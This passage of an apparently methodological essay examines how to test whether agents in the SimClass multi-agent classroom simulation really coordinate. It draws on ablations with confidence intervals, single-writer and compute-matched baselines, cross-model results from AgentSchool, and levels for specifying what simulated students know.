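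(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Stripping the prompts lowers the rate by 10 points (interval −3 to 23), so the deleted lines might have no effect or account for a large part of the pattern. Hiding the turns lowers it by another 25 points (interval 14 to 36), so the agents' access to one another's turns matters. In the remaining 20% of cases, the teacher had the classmate's idea independently.

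This would be good evidence for emergent coordination, as long as no remaining line tells the teacher to build on classmates' remarks. If the version with hidden turns had instead produced 50 handovers, the difference would be only 3 points, with an interval from −9 to 16. Most of the apparent teamwork would then come from agents responding separately to the same learner.

A small study could easily miss the effect. With 20 disruptions per version and the original rates, the interval for the effect of hiding the turns would run from −3 to 53 points, which includes zero. Since every version receives the same disruptions, an analysis that compares the versions message by message would usually be more precise than this formula.

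### One writer on the same budget

In the single-writer version, one model receives all the role prompts and the conversation so far, and writes the next few turns for the whole cast. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, made a similar comparison using the now very old models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Pairs of characters with private goals had to bargain, find a mutual friend or settle another social matter. In one version, a single model wrote the whole dialogue. In another, separate agents knew only their own character's goals and secrets. In a third, the separate agents could also see each other's private information.

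Zhou and colleagues ran 450 simulations for each model and version, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals. The single writer scored higher than the separate agents with private information, and human judges found its dialogues more natural. Sharing the private information brought the separate agents to about the same level when they looked for a mutual friend, but not when they bargained. The single writer's characters always reached a deal, while separate agents sometimes walked away.

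A single model that writes the whole scene can evidently make characters cooperate very smoothly, so smooth cooperation is not evidence that separate agents coordinated. SimClass agents fall between Zhou and colleagues' two versions with separate agents, because they share the course material and chat history but not, as far as the published design shows, one another's role prompts. If a single model writing all the characters produced as many handovers as the separate agents, the separate agents might still be reacting to one another, but the designers would have to explain what the extra agents add.

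A fair comparison also has to equalise the number of model calls. SimClass uses one call to choose a speaker and another to write the turn, so four turns take eight calls. With eight calls, a single writer could draft several scenes and choose one by a rule fixed in advance.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single models with five kinds of multi-agent system on question answering, giving each the same limit on reasoning text. At every limit except the smallest, the single model was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% correct and two debating agents averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the debating agents averaged 37.0% and the single model 29.0%.

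Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. If Y is the correct answer, C the full information available to one model, and M the messages that agents produce from it, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Messages made from C cannot contain more information about the answer than C itself. The result assumes a model that uses all of C perfectly. Real models can miss information in a long or noisy input, so agents that filter it or check one another may do as well as a single model given all of C.

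Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies with a total of 516 multi-agent configurations. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models that could give several independent answers or had a matched budget. Of the 123 configurations that had beaten a single quick answer, 53 no longer did so when the single model could answer several times and combine the results. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures do not represent the whole field. Still, they are a good reason to distrust comparisons in which the group does more work than the single model.

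In the same author's own experiment, a debate among five copies of Llama was about as accurate as independent answers that used a similar amount of compute, but it ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Systems with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how their agents affect one another. These studies also used questions with correct answers, whereas a classroom may have several good ways to deal with a learner who wants steak.

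### Changing the model

A pattern that occurs on GLM-4 but not on other models may come from GLM-4's training. That explanation is less likely if the pattern recurs on several models, although they may all have been trained on similar stories about classrooms. A more revealing test would run the teacher agent on one model and the classmates on another. The teacher would then be less likely to produce a smart kitchen merely because the same network had already produced a chef robot.

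Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSchool*, show how much the choice of model can matter. They simulated a geography lesson on five models, with two kinds of student and three kinds of teacher. Their own student agents had an explicit record of what they knew and misunderstood, while the baseline students mainly played a role. Their own teacher adapted to the students, a second was a simpler baseline, and a third followed a fixed lesson script. The following scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well their own students mastered the material on average:

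| Model | Adaptive teacher | Baseline teacher | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average (calculated) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The adaptive teacher outperformed a fixed script on GPT-5 but did no better than the script across the five models. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage depends on the model. They limit their claim to comparisons within the simulator because they have not calibrated the scores against real classrooms.

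The SimClass experiments would benefit from a scripted teacher, an agent that ignores the disruption and delivers the next piece of lecture script. This agent would resume the lesson at once without any coordination, so the speed of the return to the lesson is informative only alongside the handover rate.

Ye and colleagues also simulated 11 students at recess. When two of them were aggressive, those two drifted away from the group over 300 rounds and the others grew closer. AgentSchool updates the strength of each relationship by a rule that raises it after friendly contact and lowers it after conflict, so the rule itself may produce some of what looks like the group uniting against the aggressive students. Applying the same rule to shuffled encounters would show how much of the pattern it produces without the agents reacting to one another.

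### Students who know different things

The published versions of SimClass's role prompts describe how the classmates talk but not what they know. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that this is a serious gap in any simulation of students. A capable model can't forget what it has learned, so when it plays a beginner, its mistakes may be superficial departures from expert reasoning. They call this the competence paradox. AgentSchool's baseline students may be an example, since they showed exactly two misconceptions in all 15 combinations of model and teacher.

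Yuan and colleagues want designers to specify what a simulated student knows at each moment, where its errors come from and how its knowledge changes. They propose five levels for reporting this:

| Level | What the designers specify |
|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing about the student's knowledge |
| E1 | Fixed knowledge or typical errors |
| E2 | Knowledge that changes with progress through the course |
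| E3 | Stable misconceptions or strategies that cause the errors |
| E4 | Knowledge and learning fitted to data from real students |

Based on their published prompts, the SimClass classmates are at E0. This matters less for claims about coordination than for claims about learning, because two agents can react to each other regardless of what they know. It matters a great deal if researchers use a simulated learner to test the classroom, because they must then specify what distracts the learner and what would regain its attention.

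Giving the agents different knowledge would also make coordination easier to detect. Suppose only the Note Taker's input mentions that the learner confused training with testing in an earlier lesson. If the teacher agent uses that confusion to bring the learner back after a disruption, it must have learned of it from the Note Taker, much as agents in Park and colleagues' town could hear of the party only from one another. No prompt should instruct the Note Taker to reveal the confusion or the teacher to ask about it.

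The test may be difficult. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with the four candidates, all five agents disclosed all their private information in only 6% of cases, although the same model chose correctly 92.5% of the time when it received all the evidence at once. Stronger models may share more. Researchers should measure how often agents share facts separately from how often they use them, because a teacher agent can't build on a fact that the Note Taker hasn't shared.
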